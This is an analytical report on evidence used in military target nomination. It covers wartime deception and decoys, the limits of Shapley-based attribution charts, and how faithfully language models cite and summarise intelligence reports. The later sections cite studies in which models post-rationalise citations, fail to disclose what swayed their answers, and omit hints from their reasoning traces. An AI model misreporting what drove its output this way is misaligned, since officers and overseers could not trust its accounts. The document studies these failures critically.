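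German intelligence also made the deception easier because it had several competing services and no central office to compare their reports. In a passage quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, Howard describes German officers in comfortable postings such as Lisbon and Madrid who felt they justified their posts as long as they sent some kind of information. Such an officer would have little reason to report doubts about a star agent.

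### Decoys in Kosovo

NATO encountered decoys in its 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, and a NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) remembered seeing more of them as the war went on. The records do not show that decoys account for most of the strikes that went wrong, although the popular story is that cheap decoys fooled an expensive air force. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* ran under a headline about fake guns and painted roads.

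The story is persuasive in large part because counts of what NATO hit differ so widely. The table combines figures from the RAND study *Disjointed War* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000).

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
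| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Newsweek's figures came from investigators who had searched Kosovo on the ground. Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, compared their total of 58 accurate strikes with the 744 that NATO had "confirmed". In Air & Space Forces Magazine, a writer who had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign replied that the 58 came from a working draft and that the Yugoslavs had used about a hundred transporters to remove damaged vehicles before the search began. RAND doubted that the Yugoslavs had removed many, because the investigators found no drag marks and the departing units seemed to have plenty of undamaged equipment. It concluded that the damage was fairly modest.

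None of this makes decoys the main explanation. NATO examined 181 claimed hits on tanks and self-propelled guns, and The Independent reported the results:

| Finding | Claims |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found on site | 26 |
| Supported by several sources | 67 |
| Same vehicle reported more than once | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Decoys were 5% of these claims, and duplicate reports were twice as common. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes across all target types. RAND attributes the campaign's poor results against ground forces mostly to cloud, rough terrain, slow communication, strict rules of engagement and the ease of hiding vehicles under trees and in villages.

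But nine is only the number of decoys that somebody recognised. NATO counted a strike as successful if at least one other source supported the pilot's report, and the aircraft's own cockpit video qualified. A convincing fake tank could pass this test because it would look real both to the pilot and on the video. The rule was therefore a reasonable check on the pilot's memory, but a much weaker check on whether the target was real. Some of the 60 unconfirmed claims could also have been decoys.

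### The RAID experiments

DARPA, the American military research agency, tested whether software could cope with deception better than people could. Its RAID programme (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) ran from 2004 to 2008 and built software to estimate where an enemy was in a city battle, what it would do next, and whether it was bluffing. Part of the software weighed a deception's drawbacks for the enemy against its benefits.

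The experiments were computer wargames between human commanders. Experienced wargamers, often retired officers, played the insurgents and could use any tactics they liked. The opposing commander had either a staff of four experts or the software, and the insurgents did not know which.

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports the first two experiments. Both sides could see all the forces on the map, so the only deception left was a feint, a movement intended to mislead. The software spotted four of the insurgents' nine feints and the staff spotted three. Both missed more than half, and the difference between them is too small to mean anything. In the second experiment, commanders using the software scored slightly better overall, averaging 75.5 against 72.3 across nine pairs of games, but that could also be chance.

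Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, describe harder games in which the insurgents could hide. The commander started with information on only about 20–25% of them, and later sightings could be wrong. To score an estimate, the researchers drew a circle around each estimated position and widened the circles until half the insurgents' real positions were inside. A smaller radius meant a better estimate.

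| Result | Software | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Radius that 60% of estimates met or beat | 76 metres | 115 metres |
| Share of estimates within 50 metres | 34% | 10% |

The software clearly did better at finding hidden fighters, but this result is weaker evidence about deception. The score leaves out the half of enemy positions furthest from the estimates, where a successful deception would probably show up. Kott and Milks acknowledge that counting 60% of positions instead of half could lead to a very different conclusion.

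They also explain why deception makes any fusion system hard to test. Let S be the true situation. The enemy distorts it, observers report the distorted version, and the software turns those reports into an estimate S′. A simple test would require the error to stay below a limit δ often enough:

P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ

Here θ is the minimum acceptable probability. But the error depends on how cunning the enemy is, so a system that passes against one enemy may fail against the next. They propose comparing the software with human experts who have the same information and produce an estimate S″:

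P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

This test is fairer to the software but less useful to an approving officer. If a decoy shifts the staff's estimate 500 metres from the real target and the software's estimate 400 metres, the software passes, but a missile aimed at either estimate still misses.

### Compromised sensors and false positions

An enemy can also tamper with the data before anyone writes a report. For example, a false navigation signal could cause an aircraft to record the wrong position for itself, the photographs it takes and the radio transmitters it locates. These would look like three inputs even though they all had the same error.

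Militaries rarely publicise successful attacks on their own systems, so it is hard to say how often false positions or altered data have led to a target nomination. Much of the open research is theoretical. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) studies networks in which an adversary controls some sensors, known as Byzantines. It develops a "soft isolation" defence against them and an optimal way to combine the remaining evidence. The thesis uses game theory because an adversary can change tactics in response to the defence.

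A defence that identifies bad sensors by their disagreement with the others works only if enough sensors are reliable or there is some outside check. A German analyst who discounted whichever agent in wartime England disagreed with the rest would have discounted an honest one, because the rest were under British control.

### When independent sensors expose a deception

The best argument for combining sources is that deceiving several at once is difficult. A false story has to match in every channel, which takes money and people and creates more chances for a mistake. German pilots, for example, recognized the fake airfields as decoys, while German intelligence went on trusting the agents.

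One sensor that the enemy can't influence can be more useful than several that it may control. Suppose a new sensor, beyond the enemy's influence, reports weapons in 90% of the buildings that have them and 5% of those that don't. In the earlier case of three reports that the enemy may have planted together, the probability of weapons was 9%. A positive report from the new sensor would raise it to 64%, and a negative one would lower it to about 1%.

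A good fake can fool two separate cameras looking at the same painted surface. A sensor that measures a different property of the object is a better check, especially if that property is hard to imitate. The sensor also has to be in use, and by 1944 Germany could rarely fly over England.

Analysts must then be willing to believe the findings. Suspicion can lead them to keep believing a false story, as it did when they dismissed the images that contradicted Curveball. An analyst who suspects a trick therefore needs to ask which of the conflicting sources the enemy could more easily have faked.

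Finally, the contradiction has to remain visible after fusion. If a formula treats the three planted reports as genuine, the score starts at 92%, and the new sensor's failure to find anything lowers it only to 54%, even though that sensor is the one source the enemy could not influence.

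## Whether feature-attribution methods can show which source mattered

Engineers often use feature-attribution methods to find out which source drove a trained model's score, because the model, unlike an explicit formula, has no list of likelihood ratios to remove one at a time. These methods give each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the score in a particular case. Adding up the numbers by source gives a breakdown such as "intercepts 60%, imagery 30%".

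A feature-attribution chart is meant to measure how much each input influenced a model's output, not where that input came from. It is not publicly known whether the Maven Smart System shows its users anything like this.

### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

Many of these charts are based on the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score and a reference score. If there are n features and v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in the set S, the share of feature i is:

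φ(i) = sum over every S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Feature i's share is the average change in the score when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The shares always add up to the full difference.

In the weapons-store example, the intercepted call raises the probability by 19 points if it comes first (from 5% to 24%) and by 35 points if it comes last (from 51% to 86%). The average increase over all six orders is 31 points for the call, 27 for the image and 23 for the informant. These are 38%, 34% and 28% of the 81-point rise.

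SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known software for applying Shapley values to models. Three features have eight combinations and thirty have more than a billion, so SHAP often estimates the values from a sample of combinations. LIME, from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum whose weights serve as the explanation. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) warns that LIME's explanations can be unstable and that a weighted sum may fit a complicated model badly.

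### Two sources that always agree

The Shapley formula requires a score for every combination of features, but most models can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide what values to fill in. The interventional version takes them from other cases, whether or not those cases match the known features, while the conditional version uses only cases that match.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example in which the choice changes the answer. In targeting terms, suppose an informant and an intercepted caller both report weapons at the same half of all buildings. The model uses only the informant's report, returning 1 if it mentions weapons and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average score at a building where both report weapons.

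| Features the model has | Interventional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Informant only | 1 | 1 |
| Call only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the model is given just the call. The interventional version fills in the informant's report at random, so the score averages 0.5. The conditional version uses only buildings with such a call, and the informant reported weapons at all of them, so the score is 1. When the results are averaged over both orders, the interventional version gives the informant 0.5 and the call 0, while the conditional version gives each of them 0.25.

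The two versions can also differ when the features don't always match. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through such a case. If the informant and the call matched 90% of the time, the conditional version would assign 0.30 to the informant and 0.20 to the call, and the interventional version would still assign nothing to the call.

Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional version correct, because a feature that the model ignores should get no credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes a use for each version. The interventional version suits a loan applicant who wants to know what the model used, and the conditional version suits a biologist who wants to know what genetic data imply about a disease. An approving officer could reasonably want to know either. The interventional answer shows that the score will not change if the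 translator withdraws the call, while the conditional answer reflects the information about weapons that the call carried, even though the model never read it. Neither answer shows whether the caller copied the informant or saw the weapons independently, because the data would look the same in either case.

The interventional version also has to run the model on combinations that never occur in practice, such as a building where the informant reports weapons and the caller doesn't. Suppose that a trained model returns 1 when both report weapons and 0 when neither does. Let a be its output when only the informant reports them, and b its output when only the caller does. No training case constrains a or b, but the informant's interventional share is:

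φ(informant) = 0.25 × (1 + a − b)

The informant gets all of the credit if a is 1 and b is 0, half if a and b are equal, and none if a is 0 and b is 1. Three models that agree on every real building could therefore produce three different charts.

Real sources seldom match perfectly, but they are often correlated, for instance because operators aim a camera based on a tip. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that with two correlated features, some of the filled-in cases lie well outside the training data. The conditional version avoids this, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that it requires a separate model of how the features are related. For intelligence reports, building that model could require knowing which sources copied from others.

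### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader limit on methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score over the reference cases. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect.

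The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some reference cases lie outside that neighbourhood.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any specified way near the case and differently further away. Ordinary neural networks usually qualify.

Under these assumptions, no one using the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at how the score responds to small changes in the feature. Suppose a model's only feature is the age of a report. A ten-day-old report scores 0.8, and the average over the reference cases is 0.5, so age gets an attribution of +0.3. The score could be rising or falling with age at ten days, because curves of both kinds can pass through 0.8 and average 0.5, so the +0.3 doesn't show whether a slightly newer report would score higher.

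Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests with neural networks on eight standard datasets. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and other simple local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

Some attributions may still be useful, because the theorem is about the worst case and doesn't cover models that only add up weighted features. It also doesn't directly cover yes-or-no features such as "intercept present", which can't change by a small amount. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking a specific question and rerunning the model with changed inputs to answer it. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

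*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, stable if retraining doesn't reverse it, and complete if it ranks every feature without ties. The three conflict because equally good models can produce opposite rankings. If engineers retrained the model in the two-source example and the new model used only the call, every score would stay the same but the interventional chart would reverse. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their rankings measure a feature's overall importance, however, while an officer's chart would explain a single nomination.

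### How often the charts disagree

Disagreement is also common for individual cases. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used SHAP to compare models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' attributions was below 0.5. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. An engineer's choice of model type could therefore change which source appears to matter most, even if every score stays on the same side of the threshold.

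Different methods can also disagree about the same model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to resolve the disagreement.

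Attribution methods still disagree in recent work. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, reports that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. A chart showing only the two or three largest bars could hide how much the methods agree on the other features.

Rounding an input can change an attribution chart. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping a continuous feature, age, into bands without retraining the model. The SHAP attribution changed substantially in 45–94% of cases, depending on the test, without changing the predicted class. LIME's results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers repeated the same calculation. Militaries could easily make a similar change by recording a report as "under 30 days old" instead of giving its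 exact age.

### Grouping features by source

One way to address these problems is to treat each source as a single player. An intercept might supply a source score, a time and the translator's confidence. If these are grouped, how a method divides credit among the three no longer matters. Grouping also makes exact calculation practical. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) computed Shapley values for six data sources, which have only 64 combinations.

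Grouped shares can also reveal a failing sensor. *Efficient Multimodal Beam Prediction for Real-World 6G UAV Communications via Image-Position-Synthetic Fusion* (2026) studied a model that helps direct radio beams to drones. When the researchers corrupted the images, the images' share of the model's accuracy fell sharply and another input's share rose.

Even with grouping, someone still has to choose the reference. The dementia study used two, an average input and a sample of real participants, and got different answers for one of its ways of handling missing data. In targeting, the choice could greatly change how much credit a source gets. If the reference is ordinary buildings with an average score of 5%, a score of 86% leaves 81 points to divide. If the reference is past nominations with an average of 80%, only 6 points are left. A kind of intercept present in nearly all those nominations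 would then get little credit, even if the model relied on it heavily.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as one source. If the intercepted caller in the weapons-store example was repeating the informant, it makes sense to group the two by origin. The image's share then falls from 34% to 28%, although neither the image nor the model has changed. The chart still breaks down a score of 86%, when the correct figure is about 61%, so it can accurately describe a wrong score. Engineers also can't group the inputs by origin without knowing their lineage.

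Percentages can also hide the fact that a source counted against the nomination. At the disputed building, where the classifier detected a bakery, the Shapley values are +54 points for the informant, +49 for the intercepted call and −22 for the image. A chart that ignores the signs shows the informant at 43%, the call at 39% and the image at 17%, so the best reason for doubt looks like weak support. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) warns that absolute values hide signs and cancellation, and calculates a separate joint effect for image and text. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) separates what each source contributes alone from what the sources duplicate and what they provide only together. A large duplicated part would be a useful warning to an analyst, though two honest witnesses would produce one just as a copied report would.

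### Reporting a range across models

Another reply is to calculate the chart for many models that are about equally accurate, known as a Rashomon set, and report the range. In *CASHomon Sets* (2026), the importance of some features ranged from none to the highest, depending on the model. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the feature ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-best trees. On one banking dataset, the correlation was −0.22. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the correlation to 0.64, so a moderate number of models can remove much of the instability.

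Caraker and colleagues instead average the SHAP values across models. They report that with at least 25 models, rankings reverse less than 1% of the time, but features that carry the same information tie. In the two-source example, averaging the SHAP values from a model that uses only the informant and one that uses only the call gives each source 0.25, the same as the conditional result.

A range or average is less misleading than one unstable chart, but it describes a family of models, and the officer's score comes from only one of them. It is probably most useful for deciding when to investigate. If credit shifts between the informant and the call from one model to another, the training data can't distinguish their effects, and someone should check whether one source is repeating the other.

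Engineers could also show the interventional and conditional results together, since *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers a way to combine them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. A chart for an approving officer would need to show at least the reference, the method for filling in missing features, and the sign of each attribution.

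### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a technically sound explanation may not help people notice that a model is wrong. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Some models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and these lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw heatmaps showing that the models relied on irrelevant features such as bone density, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

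Explanations also often add little to accuracy when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations increased trust but did not significantly improve accuracy, which would be a bad result for an approving officer.

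The US Army Research Laboratory has studied written explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested 320 people and found that a language model's explanations did not improve accuracy over the prediction alone. With explanations, people followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants recovered from 16.2% of wrong predictions when they saw a language model's explanation and 37.5% when they saw the predicted probabilities. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

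Part of the difficulty is that people misread explanations. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while using attribution charts. With signed bars, the students mostly reasoned by adding the bars up, often looking only at the largest. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions from heatmaps. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Participants were right 69% of the time with fully correct heatmaps and 52.5% of the time when only 55% of the highlighted area was correct. Even in the fully correct group, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern the AI used.

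*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. In the study, 42 people used a deliberately weakened model for predicting bicycle rentals, with plots of each feature's contribution. They made smaller errors than the model and picked out where it went wrong 33% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. However, the study had no comparison group without plots, so common sense about bicycles may explain part of the result. The participants also knew that the model was flawed and practised on 16 cases with immediate feedback. Approving officers seldom get feedback that quickly or reliably, and none of these experiments tested such officers or used plots of intelligence sources.

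### What "intercepts 60%, imagery 30%" means

Suppose a nomination scores 90%, the reference score is 10%, and the chart shows "intercepts 60%, imagery 30%, other 10%". The intercepts then account for 48 of the 80 points between the two scores, the imagery for 24 and the other inputs for 8. All three models in the table would produce this same chart.

| How the model combines intercepts and imagery | Score without intercepts | Score without imagery |
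|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own points | 42% | 66% |
| They overlap, and intercepts alone are enough | 66% | 90% |
| Most of the effect requires both | 18% | 42% |

If the threshold for nomination were 50%, losing the intercepts would prevent the nomination under two of these models but not the third. Losing the imagery would prevent it only under the model that requires both sources.

The officer can infer from the chart that intercepts moved this model's score further from this reference than imagery did, under one way of dividing the credit. If the chart omits plus and minus signs, the officer can't tell whether each source raised or lowered the score. The 60% is not the probability that the intercepts are correct, and it doesn't mean that the imagery independently confirms them. It also doesn't show how many calls there were or how old they are.

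As with an explicit formula, the score recalculated without each source would be more useful to the officer than each source's percentage share. With five sources, an engineer can score every combination in 32 runs, including those that leave out two sources suspected of sharing an origin. The training data should include real cases in which each source was missing. Otherwise, "no intercept" is another input the model hasn't been trained on, and the resulting score may be arbitrary.

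## Whether a language model's citations show which reports it used

A language model can give an approving officer a written summary with a report number after each sentence, which a score and an attribution chart don't provide. The officer can read each cited report, but the number shows only where the officer might find support for the sentence. The model may have taken the claim from a report it doesn't cite, from the wording of the analyst's question, or from text it learned in training.

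Maven already uses language models, but public accounts don't give error rates for the models' summaries or citations. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists automated reports and summaries among possible uses in intelligence, but those suggestions came from the chatbot Copilot. The experiments in this section used trivia, medical texts and web research, so error rates for secret intelligence reports could be higher or lower.

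### From a folder of reports to a summary

Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical example. The researchers split Wikipedia articles into passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). A keyword search picked 30 passages, and a second program reranked them. The model then received the top five and wrote an answer with citations.

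In the weapons-store example, information could disappear at every step:

| Step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Splitting | The informant's claim is in one passage, and the remark that the informant never entered the locked room is in the next |
| Searching | The translator's correction calls the building "the old dairy", so a search for its address misses it |
| Ranking | A report that the room was empty comes sixth, and the model receives five |
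| Condensing | An informant who "may have seen crates" and a caller who "seemed to mean weapons" become "Two sources report weapons in the building" |

The summary doesn't show the first three losses, because a model can't cite text it never received. The search can also make one source look like several. In a similar test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), all five passages came from a single document for 186 of 499 questions. Five passages from one interrogation could likewise reach the model with five different citation numbers.

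Newer models accept much longer inputs, so a system can give them more than five passages. In 2023, researchers found that models often missed information in the middle of a long input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, show that this problem is now small. When they changed the position of the one useful document among 20, GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 2.7 points in English but 6.2 in Arabic.

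Models still make more errors on long inputs, though length may not be the main cause. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median loss of 10.4 points across 26 models when the input grew from about 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), surrounding a fact with statements in the same format cut accuracy to between 11% and 21%, while neutral filler did little harm. An intelligence file probably resembles the harder case, since it may contain dozens of similar reports about neighbouring buildings.

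### How hedges disappear

Condensing can change how certain a claim sounds even if it keeps every fact. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite single sentences, then had another model judge whether the stated certainty had changed. The stated certainty changed in 55.7% of cases when Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote scientific findings as news, and in 27.4% when it paraphrased radiology reports, which are probably closer to intelligence reports. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

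Repeated rewriting can make a report sound even more certain. The smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had raised the certainty of radiology sentences in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. The certainty of an intelligence summary could rise in the same way when several headquarters rewrite it in turn and it later returns as evidence.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) found much larger losses when three models released in 2025 summarised clinical notes for the next doctor. The summaries kept only 50–55% of the marked findings. Fewer than half of the findings they kept had the original level of certainty, and about 40% had become definite statements. Instructing the models to preserve uncertainty raised the share with the original level to 56–63%.

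By contrast, when models rewrote whole radiology reports, Belem and colleagues found changes in only 2–5% of the sentences they could match. The two groups counted differently. More than a third of the phrases that Du and colleagues marked are plain negations such as "no evidence of", and automatic matching may have missed some that the models reworded. Belem and colleagues didn't check their whole-report measure against human judgments. The true rate for a careful summary could be anywhere between these results, but both groups found that the errors usually make claims sound more certain.

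Merging reports can also hide that they share an origin. If the intercepted caller was repeating what the informant said, "Two sources report weapons" counts one source twice, even though both citations would lead to real reports that mention weapons.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct if the cited report supports the sentence. Wallat and colleagues call it faithful only if the report also helped cause the model to write the sentence. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that happens to agree. Such a citation is correct but unfaithful, and Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

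The difference between where a model got a claim and what it cites would matter for a site like the one in Minab. If a model had learned from old web pages that a building belonged to a naval base, it could repeat that claim and cite a new report that mentions the base only in passing. The claim would then look as recent as the report, although it came from training text many years old.

Some systems add citations after the model has written its answer. Such a citation can be correct, but the process that chose it was separate from the one that wrote the sentence. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found that this method provides citations for more statements, but that citing during writing is more precise. A citation made during writing can show which reports the model used, but it isn't guaranteed to.

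### How often the cited source supports the sentence

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 language models search the web for answers to questions and write reports with citations. A language model then compared the claims with the cited pages. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which let the models search more, lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

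The scoring was strict because it treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. Other tests gave quite different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises one that found citation accuracy of 78–94% and another in which the best score for citation quality was 65%. The decline with more searching is therefore better evidence than any single percentage, since the same scoring applied throughout.

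Requiring exact quotations makes checking easier. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about medical guidelines and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. Nearly all of Claude's other quotations supported part of the claim. The same guidelines often contained better quotations, and adding them raised the share of Claude's claims that were fully supported to 85.1%.

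A citation that supports only part of a claim could easily mislead an officer. If a model writes "crates of ammunition" and quotes a report that mentions only "crates", the quotation supports part of the claim but not the presence of ammunition, which is the reason for the strike.

### How often the citation reflects what the model used

Faithfulness is harder to measure, because a faithful citation and an unfaithful one can look identical. Wallat and colleagues tested it by copying a few words from a model's answer into a passage that didn't support the claim, then asking the question again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, the model had probably matched words instead of citing the passage the claim came from. Command R+, a 2024 model built for cited answers, cited the altered passage 57% of the time when that passage was in the original search results but hadn't been cited,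 and 12% of the time when the passage was random.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and found lower rates, between 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on a set drawn from the web. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

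They also tested three versions of the model trained with rewards for finding correct answers. None was clearly more faithful, and one was slightly less faithful. Neither study tested a current frontier model, so the percentages are useful mainly as evidence that the problem exists.

A model can also make the opposite error and fail to cite a report that influenced its output. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes one question for which the software retrieved ten documents. The model cited exactly the two listed in a human-made answer key, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed either the answer or the set of citations. The citations would have passed an ordinary check, though a single example can't show how common this error is.

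### Whether models disclose what changed their answers

An officer could ask the model what it relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 frontier models and 1,708 questions, adding a user's suggested answer to each question. The model had to end its answer by naming any information it depended on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present, but in at most one of four reruns without it. The table gives five of the results.

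| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

Suggestions seldom changed these models' answers, so the models failed to disclose a suggestion's influence in a small share of cases. But an analyst's request can also contain a suggestion. "Summarise the evidence that this building stores weapons" may influence the draft more than any report does, and the draft would still cite only reports.

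Zhou and colleagues tested retrieved passages only on small open models. Before extra training, one of these models tended to make the opposite mistake, crediting a passage that had made no difference. Training it on examples labelled by such reruns raised its accuracy from 66% to between 77% and 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal more than the answer does. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint in 93% of its reasoning traces and none of its final answers. A system that saves only the finished summary would discard the fuller record of what the model considered.

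The traces aren't a complete record either. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which hints changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. A hint may slightly bias many sentences, so that its effect builds up without any one sentence looking wrong. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no effect. Both points are reasons not to rely on searching the trace for a report's number to test whether the report influenced the answer.

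### When reports conflict or differ in reliability

When two reports contradict each other, a summary should usually include both, with their grades, but many tests don't reward this. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gives models one reliable and one unreliable document with different answers, and marks a response wrong if it tries to give both answers. That suits a trivia question, but a model that learned to settle every conflict would remove the disagreement an approving officer most needs to see. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how models handle conflicting evidence, but treats every document as equally trustworthy.

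Models are also poor at judging which source deserves more weight. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, by asking them for a number and then telling them that a named news site had given a different one. The models changed their answers almost as much for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. A site's popularity affected their answers about twice as much as its reliability did, though both effects were small. Asking the models to rate the source first helped somewhat.

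A secret informant has no public reputation, so a model would have to rely on the Admiralty grade in the report. Models differ greatly in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a source that was always wrong and varied its stated accuracy. Google's Gemma followed the source 1.3% of the time when the stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% when it was 90%. A Claude model's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's changed little. Following a source described as 90% accurate isn't necessarily a mistake, but the same grade could carry very different weight if the model were replaced.

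On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time provides no information, and one that is never right provides evidence against the answer it suggests. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models mistakenly moved towards the suggested answer in both cases. An informant's claim may therefore sway a model even when the model is also warned that the informant is unreliable.

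### What a cited sentence adds to a score

A citation gives an officer somewhere to start checking, which a score of 86% does not. The officer can open the cited report, see that the informant was only guessing, and find the date of information if somebody recorded it. Even an incorrect citation is useful, because a reader can discover that the report doesn't support the sentence.

Correct citations don't show whether two reports came from the same person, whether the search missed a third that contradicts them, or whether the model would have written the same sentence without the reports it cites. When the stakes are high, Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model, leaving out one piece of information each time. For 20 reports, that takes 20 runs, or 80 if each is done four times to allow for random variation.

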